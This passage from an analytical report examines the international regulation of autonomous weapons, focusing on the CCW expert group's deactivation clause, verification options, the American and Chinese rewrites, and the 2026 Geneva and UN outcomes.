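Mittelsteadt proposes detecting changes between visits with a sensor that measures the faint electromagnetic radiation from a running computer. It would learn the machine's normal pattern and report anything unfamiliar. A similar method detected malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time in DARPA-funded research. False alarms could be a bigger problem, because ageing circuits, power lines and jammers all alter the radiation. If each of 400 vehicles had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each day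 (an invented rate), inspectors would have to explain four alarms a day on average.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers attaching secure devices to AI chips to check that the chips follow agreed rules. It focuses on data centres but suggests that the devices might be adapted for drones. The paper acknowledges that a state could end the checking and break its commitments at any time, but argues that the arrangement could still be stable if both sides want it and each can respond in kind. Those conditions are least likely to hold in a war, when the stop function matters most.

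The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says it is cautiously optimistic about verifying AI in general, but it doubts that methods developed by industry will protect secrets as well as states demand in arms control. War on the Rocks is more pessimistic, arguing that each additional measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information, and that attempts to limit the exposure leave doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand more assurance.

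Türkiye has already objected to one kind of access. According to the United Nations transcript, it stated for the record that the GGE's report does not require states to share source code, training data or "proprietary technologies", and should not restrict legitimate research, development and industry. The statement was not a formal reservation, because the report is not a treaty, but it suggests that Türkiye, a major exporter of armed drones, would probably resist such terms in a treaty.

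Türkiye's position would rule out a compulsory version of Mittelsteadt's verification zones if inspectors had to read the code inside them, but it would not rule out demonstrations or hardware inspections. A state could also choose to let inspectors read the code of a simple stop controller, which is unlikely to contain the state's most valuable secrets.

### Whether an agreement needs inspections

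Mittelsteadt argues that arms control for AI "lacks teeth" without verification. He borrows a standard short of certainty from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who wanted to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit. He thinks a method that falls short of this standard can still help if it leaves a potential violator unsure whether it would be caught.

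Nitze's standard is less demanding for stop functions than it sounds, because a rival gains little military advantage from a drone that its own crew cannot call off. The advantage comes from letting drones attack without waiting for approval, and a state that discovered a rival doing this during a war could make the same change to its own drones within a day. But such an agreement would be meant to prevent a race to remove approval, and civilians would suffer much of the harm from that race.

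States have sometimes limited their use of weapons without inspections. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that states have refrained from using certain weapons or tactics even in total war (CNAS 2022). The CCW's 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons has no inspections, and no army is known to have used such lasers widely since. The Mine Ban Treaty changed what armies bought and laid, although its fact-finding missions have never been used. These cases are good evidence that an agreement can be useful without verification.

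It is weaker evidence for a rule about stop functions. Blinded soldiers and buried mines can be found, so violations have a fair chance of being discovered, but a missing abort function leaves no distinctive injury. States also give up weapons more easily when they do not think they need them. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all left the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025 and 2026 because of the threat from Russia.

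Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre prefer to begin with *confidence-building measures*, steps such as notifications and hotlines that make an accidental war less likely. In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), they propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union regulated dangerous manoeuvres between their ships. States could:

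- notify each other before sending autonomous systems into disputed areas
- set up a hotline for questions about a machine's behaviour
- mark machines with paint, lights or radio signals to show how autonomous they are
- keep autonomous systems out of some areas, such as demilitarised zones and the paths of airliners
- agree that a machine will fire only if someone fires at it first

The advantage of such rules is that other states can watch how a machine behaves even though they cannot see its code. Markings are the weakest of these ideas. Horowitz and Scharre admit that markings would work only if states had strong reasons to be truthful, and a drone that can switch modes in flight would need a marking that changes with its mode.

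These measures have a mixed record. India and China fought on their border in 2020 despite several agreements, although both sides generally avoided firearms, which probably reduced deaths. The United States and China signed agreements on military encounters in 1998 and 2014, but incidents at sea and in the air continued.

A hotline between neighbouring states would depend on a working recall. Suppose a drone approaches a border at 50 m/s, and it takes eight minutes for the neighbour to call, an officer to find the right crew and the crew to turn the drone around. To prevent a crossing, the neighbour has to start calling while the drone is at least 24 km away. If the link to the drone has failed, its owner can only tell the neighbour that the approach is unintended. But if the drone turns back, the neighbour can watch it do so on radar, at a time and place the owner did not choose.

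## The Geneva talks and the clause on deactivation

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). By December 2025 their draft contained a clause on deactivation, the closest they have come to a treaty rule on stopping these weapons. The clause would require less than it seems to, and in September 2026 the United States and China proposed versions that would leave more to each state's discretion.

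### From expert meetings to a draft text

The talks began as informal meetings of experts, and the GGE took over in 2017. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes the group as open to all parties to the CCW, other states, and international and non-governmental organisations. Only the parties take decisions, and they do so by consensus.

In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles. They affirm that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, that people remain responsible because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine, and that reducing risks should be part of designing, testing and deploying the weapons. None of the principles mentions stopping or deactivating a weapon. However, according to a later description by the US delegation, the group accepted in one paragraph of its 2019 report that the law might require people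 to intervene in a weapon's operation where feasible.

In 2021 the CCW's five-yearly review conference failed to agree to negotiate a treaty. Two years later the parties gave the group its first three-year mandate, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus. They did not decide whether the instrument would be binding. The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* notes that the parties hoped the group would finish before the end of 2025. The group needed 30 days of formal meetings and took until September 2026.

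The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024, a single draft that he revised during the talks. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* reports that in September 2025 delegations were still debating which weapons the text covers and what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" means. The deactivation clause is part of the second debate because the draft lists deactivation among five measures for keeping such control.

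### What the clause of December 2025 asks for

The clause is paragraph 7D in the third section of the rolling text of 18 December 2025. According to the GGE on LAWS, states should ensure that the weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation.

The clause is a recommendation because it says "should", whereas the draft uses "must" and "prohibited" for most of the duties it presents as law. However, the next paragraph says that states must take the listed measures into account when they design, develop and use the weapons. A state would therefore have to consider a way of deactivating its munition, but could decide against one.

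The same section prohibits using a weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the law requires. If a munition could meet that standard only with an abort function, using it without one would be unlawful regardless of paragraph 7D. A weapon reviewer might find this prohibition more useful than the deactivation clause.

*"Timely"* does not specify what the deactivation has to be in time for, so a government could pick whichever purpose its weapon already serves. Suppose a munition takes 60 seconds to carry out an order to deactivate. That is fast enough if a ceasefire begins while it is circling with half an hour of fuel left, but too slow if it is eight seconds from hitting a bus. If the concern is that a farmer might find the warhead a week later, even a full day would be fast enough.

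*"And/or"* means that either half of the clause is enough:

| Hypothetical munition | Can people deactivate it in time? | Does it have a built-in mechanism? | Does it meet the clause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator can call it off, but it may stay live after a crash | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nobody can call it off, but its fuze battery dies within a day | No | Yes | Yes |
| An operator can call it off, and its fuze battery dies within a day | Yes | Yes | Yes |
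| Nobody can call it off, and it may stay live for years | No | No | No |

The second munition could hit the bus with nobody able to intervene and still meet the clause, because its fuze would have stopped working the next day if it had missed. Many munitions already have electronic fuzes that depend on a battery, so a manufacturer might meet the clause without changing anything.

Replacing "and/or" with "and" would make the clause too strict. An armed ground vehicle that stops on command and drives back to its depot does not need to destroy itself. The drafters combined two tasks in one sentence, ending an attack and making safe whatever is left afterwards. Not every weapon needs both.

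The word "deactivated" is also a problem because it fits an order to disable a machine better than an order to stop or recall it. Deactivating an aircraft in the air makes it crash, whereas a wave-off lets it fly on. The clause doesn't say who must be able to deactivate the weapon, what should happen when the link fails, or how often deactivation may fail.

### American and Chinese rewrites

The fullest public record of the September 2026 debate is a set of unofficial automatic transcripts from the United Nations. They contain obvious errors, such as "laws" for "LAWS", so they show each state's position more reliably than its exact words.

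The clause had probably changed by then. In a statement delivered on 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked states to keep the ability to "deactivate or neutralize" a weapon. The United Arab Emirates described the clause in similar terms and welcomed it as a safeguard for when a system departs from its task or from the law. Neither mentioned self-destruction as an alternative. If the chair had dropped that alternative, he had closed much of the gap left by "and/or", though a state could still argue that a battery running out "neutralizes" a munition.

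The United States objected to "timely" because humanitarian law sets no general time limit on how long a weapon may operate. It proposed two measures instead. Under the first, which borrows wording from the CCW's rule on anti-vehicle mines, people would neutralise or deactivate a weapon, as far as feasible, once it no longer served the military purpose for which they activated it. Under the second, they would redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, or otherwise monitor the weapon and intervene, as far as feasible and as the law on attacks requires.

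Splitting the clause is an improvement because it separates ending an attack from cleaning up afterwards, and because it mentions cancelling an engagement, which the December text did not. The American delegation said it was responding to Ireland and others, who worried about how much time could pass between a person's judgement and the weapon's effects.

The weakness in the American wording is the word "feasible", because the text does not specify whether feasibility is judged when the munition is designed or once it is in the air. If a manufacturer saves money by leaving out the receiver that would let an operator abort, cancelling the attack is not feasible once the munition is in the air, so the measure requires nothing. If states instead had to judge feasibility at the design stage, the buyer would have to explain why it accepted a munition without the receiver.

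The United States also told the group that three measures are always necessary under the law on attacks: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. It did not include deactivation or intervention, which it said are sometimes not feasible.

China proposed that states incorporate appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities, as needed, when they develop the weapons. The timing is an advantage, because engineers can still add a receiver or a second fuze at that stage. But "appropriate" and "as needed" leave the decision to the developer. China's 2022 working paper was much firmer. It listed five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon, one of which was that nobody can terminate it.

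The three versions treat the first two munitions from the table above as follows:

| Wording | Can be called off, but may stay live after a crash | Cannot be called off, but its fuze dies within a day |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Meets it | Meets it |
| United States | Meets it if making the warhead safe was not feasible | Meets it if calling it off was not feasible |
| China | Meets it if the developer saw no need for self-destruction | Meets it if the developer saw no need for deactivation |

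Several other states wanted to keep the clause. Sri Lanka tied timely deactivation to real-time human control, which it considered necessary to prevent gaps in legal responsibility. Ukraine defended the list of measures by citing parallels going back to the Hague conventions of 1907, probably including the one-hour rule for drifting naval mines. That rule is a useful precedent for the clause's supporters because it shows that states can agree on a fixed deadline instead of just "timely" deactivation.

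### Minimum or menu

The deactivation clause can be no stronger than the sentence that introduces the list of measures. An earlier draft said that states "should" ensure control through these measures, while the September draft said, roughly, that measures of control include them.

The ICRC regarded the whole list as a minimum. It argued that every autonomous weapon needs all the measures, though their details vary, and that armed forces already apply them. It also pointed out that the deactivation clause only requires people to be able to deactivate the weapon, not ever to do so, and argued that making such a modest requirement optional would leave it meaningless. Bangladesh similarly feared that permissive wording would make essential safeguards optional, and Belgium wanted the introduction to be mandatory.

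Israel saw the list as a set of practical tools that a state may use in particular circumstances, and proposed adding "where appropriate". Canada did not consider the measures to be cumulative obligations, and Australia said it could not support wording that required them in all circumstances.

These states have a reasonable point about some of the measures. An abort function adds little to an interceptor that reaches an incoming missile three seconds after launch, because nobody could use it in time. But the ICRC's reading already allows for this if the duty applies to the air-defence system as a whole, which a crew can switch off between attacks. The exceptions that Australia and Canada have in mind could also be written down. For example, a state could be required to explain in its weapon review why a particular weapon has no means of deactivation, which it need not do under the phrase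 "where appropriate".

Norway praised the chair's wording as clever because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Pakistan preferred a mandatory list but would accept the ambiguity over an openly optional one. The ambiguity helps diplomats reach agreement, but an engineer can't tell from the wording whether to install a second receiver. Ukraine similarly said that leaving terms like "control" and "judgment" undefined can be a deliberate strategy, but that states should choose it knowingly.

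### Whether people must keep the capacity to intervene

Ireland wanted to go further in another paragraph, on human judgement and control in general. Its proposal, as quoted by other delegations, would require people to judge whether using a weapon complies with the law and to remain able to act on that judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Norway and Pakistan supported this approach, and Denmark found it promising.

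Singapore objected that the proposal seemed to require constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy. It gave the example of an air-defence system facing threats that arrive within seconds, too fast for a person to intervene meaningfully. Finland shared the concern because every weapon has a point of no return, and suggested deleting the words about the whole operation. Neither objected to the deactivation clause itself, and Finland supported the chair's list of measures as examples.

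Norway answered that the proposal did not require constant control. It read the proposal to mean that if the law requires a person to make a judgement at some moment, that person must be able to apply the result to the weapon then. Norway was worried about a draft sentence that seemed to treat a decision before activation as enough. It offered an amendment stating that the duty of constant care can require people to reassess an attack when circumstances change.

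Pakistan explained the stakes most clearly by distinguishing care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. Suppose a commander studies the area carefully, launches a munition and learns ten minutes later that refugees have arrived. If the law requires only care, the commander has complied, even though the munition has no receiver and nobody can call it off. If it also requires capacity, someone should have considered before the launch whether the munition had a receiver.

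Singapore's example holds for a single engagement but is less convincing for a whole operation. During nearly all of the 2003 campaign in Iraq, no missile was approaching the Patriot batteries, and a crew could have switched the system to another mode. A workable rule would require that people remain able to intervene until a point of no return, which the state would determine in advance for each weapon. This would answer Finland's objection while keeping Ireland's aim, and it would require states to measure how late their stop orders still work.

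### What the group adopted

On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft. According to the United Nations transcript, he said he had removed a paragraph because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria regretted the loss of the paragraph, which dealt with manufacturing among other things. Under the corresponding paragraph in the December version, states were not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully.

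He did not mention the deactivation clause in his overview of the main changes. Switzerland called the draft a possible point of agreement and the minimum basis for moving forward, and Brazil warned that weakening it further would be untenable.

The following day, with work unfinished, the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic term for continuing past a deadline while keeping the official date. The group adopted its report by consensus. The chair dates the adoption to Friday 4 September, although Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported on 6 September that the text was not yet public. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has since listed the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

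The final wording of the deactivation clause remains unconfirmed, as neither the chair's later presentation of the report nor Human Rights Watch's account of it quotes the clause. Some version probably survived, since Human Rights Watch does not name deactivation among the cuts it criticises. The chair also told a preparatory meeting, according to a United Nations transcript, that the report specifies how people exercise control and lists measures for doing so. The numbering in a United Nations transcript of 4 September suggests that a clause numbered 7D in December and 38D earlier that week became 36E, but it does not show whether the final version says "timely", "to the extent feasible" or something else. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, so the earlier drafts are not a safe guide to the wording.

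According to Human Rights Watch, the final text no longer refers to design and development. This change affects the deactivation clause, whatever the clause now says, because a stop function depends on receivers, batteries and fuzes that engineers have to include from the start and a crew cannot add in the field. A rule that covers only use could still forbid an army to launch a munition it cannot control, but it would do little to stop a company from building and exporting one.

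Human Rights Watch also says the text narrowed its scope from international law in general to international humanitarian law. The chair described the scope slightly differently, as international law applicable in armed conflict. The United States had proposed similar wording, which Norway thought would still include human rights law where that applies during a war.

The report recommended that the CCW's review conference in November endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Türkiye joined the consensus but said for the record that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a binding instrument or as the basis for one.

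### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for negotiations grew quickly before the conference. In Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), 39 parties and three observer states jointly supported moving to negotiations based on the rolling text. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties in favour in August 2026. By September, 70 of the 128 parties (55 per cent) were in favour.

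Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference open formal negotiations on a binding instrument. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new CCW protocol. Existing CCW protocols include those on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

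The conference opened on 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, which could include a binding protocol. The conference's Swiss president said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so participants settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

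Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. But UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.

Accounts of who prevented a stronger result overlap but do not match exactly:

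- Advocates of a treaty blamed major military powers, including Russia and the United States, according to an Associated Press report summarised in NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).
- The Swiss broadcaster RTS, as Yeni Şafak relays it, reported that the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement.
- Reuters added Israel to the opponents and put the number of countries in favour of binding rules at around 100, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

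Russia's opposition is the easiest to confirm, because Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. It is harder to establish what each state did in the final hours. Under a consensus rule, a state that dislikes a proposal can stay silent while another objects, so other states may have opposed the proposal without saying so.

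The new mandate goes further than the old one, which called only for "elements". However, the group will presumably decide by consensus again, so the states that rejected the word "negotiate" in 2026 could also block a binding protocol in 2028.

### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions without consensus. Its resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding, but the votes show how few states oppose them. The first, adopted in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions, asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. The second passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and led to consultations in New York in May 2025.

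In November 2025 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a third resolution by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States voted against it after supporting the first two, and Russia voted against all three. In October 2026 the committee approved another resolution. The ICRC says 163 states supported it and describes it as a call to negotiate an instrument.

Committee votes and votes of the full Assembly are not directly comparable, because some delegations miss one or the other. The resolutions also asked for different things, so a state that voted to collect views in 2023 did not necessarily endorse a treaty. Even so, the 163 states far outnumber the 70 CCW parties that had called for negotiations in September, partly because many UN members do not belong to the CCW. Some governments may also find it easier to support a general call in New York than a specific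 mandate in Geneva, where their own armed forces would have to comply with the details.

### Whether to stay in the CCW

States that want a treaty can keep working in the CCW or negotiate elsewhere. Russia told the preparatory meeting that moving to another forum would be counterproductive. The United Kingdom called the CCW uniquely suited to the subject and stressed the need for legal, military and technical expertise. Austria also wanted to use the CCW, but warned that another mandate only for discussion would not settle the remaining disputes.

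The best reason to stay in the CCW talks is that they include the states that matter most for these weapons, including the United States, Russia, China, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine. A deactivation rule that they all followed would affect far more weapons than a stricter rule among states with few of them. The talks have also produced useful work. For example, the United States proposed separating cancelling an attack from making a weapon safe, even though it opposes a binding treaty.

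Because the talks run on consensus, each of these states can veto the text. A government that prefers no rule loses nothing by delay, while the others have to keep offering concessions to reach agreement. Human Rights Watch accuses some states of using the consensus rule to block progress. It is a campaigning group, but the history of the clause is consistent with its accusation, since both of the great powers that proposed new wording asked for more discretion. Consensus can still produce precise rules, such as the failure rates in the CCW's 1996 landmine protocol.

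States have twice negotiated treaties outside the CCW when they found its results too weak. Those dissatisfied with the 1996 protocol concluded the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997, and another group adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. A vote in the General Assembly is another way around a veto. In 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference, the Assembly adopted the same text by a vote within days.

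A new forum could also cover two subjects that the CCW text leaves out, the first of which is policing. The convention applies to armed conflict and, as amended in 2001, expressly excludes riots and other internal disturbances. A protocol could therefore require an army to be able to deactivate a robot, but not apply when police used the same robot against a crowd. Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty to cover policing too, told the group that references to human rights law could wait for negotiations. If those negotiations take place in the CCW, the convention's scope will remain an obstacle to covering policing.

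The second gap is verification. The December text calls for states to investigate incidents internally and encourages them to exchange experience with weapon reviews. It does not provide for inspections, reports on individual weapons or a procedure for one state to question another. In September, states also disputed draft wording on testing and traceability that could have affected what outsiders learn, and Türkiye insisted that the final report creates no duty to share source code. This gap would be easier to narrow inside the CCW than the one on policing. Parties to the landmine protocol already report each year on how they meet its technical requirements, and a new protocol could provide for similar reports on deactivation.

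Leaving the Geneva talks would probably produce a stronger treaty, but fewer of the states that build these weapons would join. This can be worthwhile for a ban on a visible weapon, because public disapproval also puts pressure on states outside the treaty. It works less well for a deactivation rule, because outsiders cannot easily see that a weapon lacks an abort function. A treaty might still influence manufacturers through their customers. If a hundred governments could buy only munitions that an operator can call off, companies that export loitering munitions would have a commercial reason to offer that function, even if their own governments had not joined.

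States can pursue both routes at once. The CCW continued talks on cluster munitions until 2011, three years after the separate treaty. States that want a firmer rule could press for one in Geneva over the next two years while drafting a version with deadlines and failure rates that they would be willing to adopt elsewhere. A credible alternative might also make the holdouts more flexible, because they could not veto a treaty negotiated without them.
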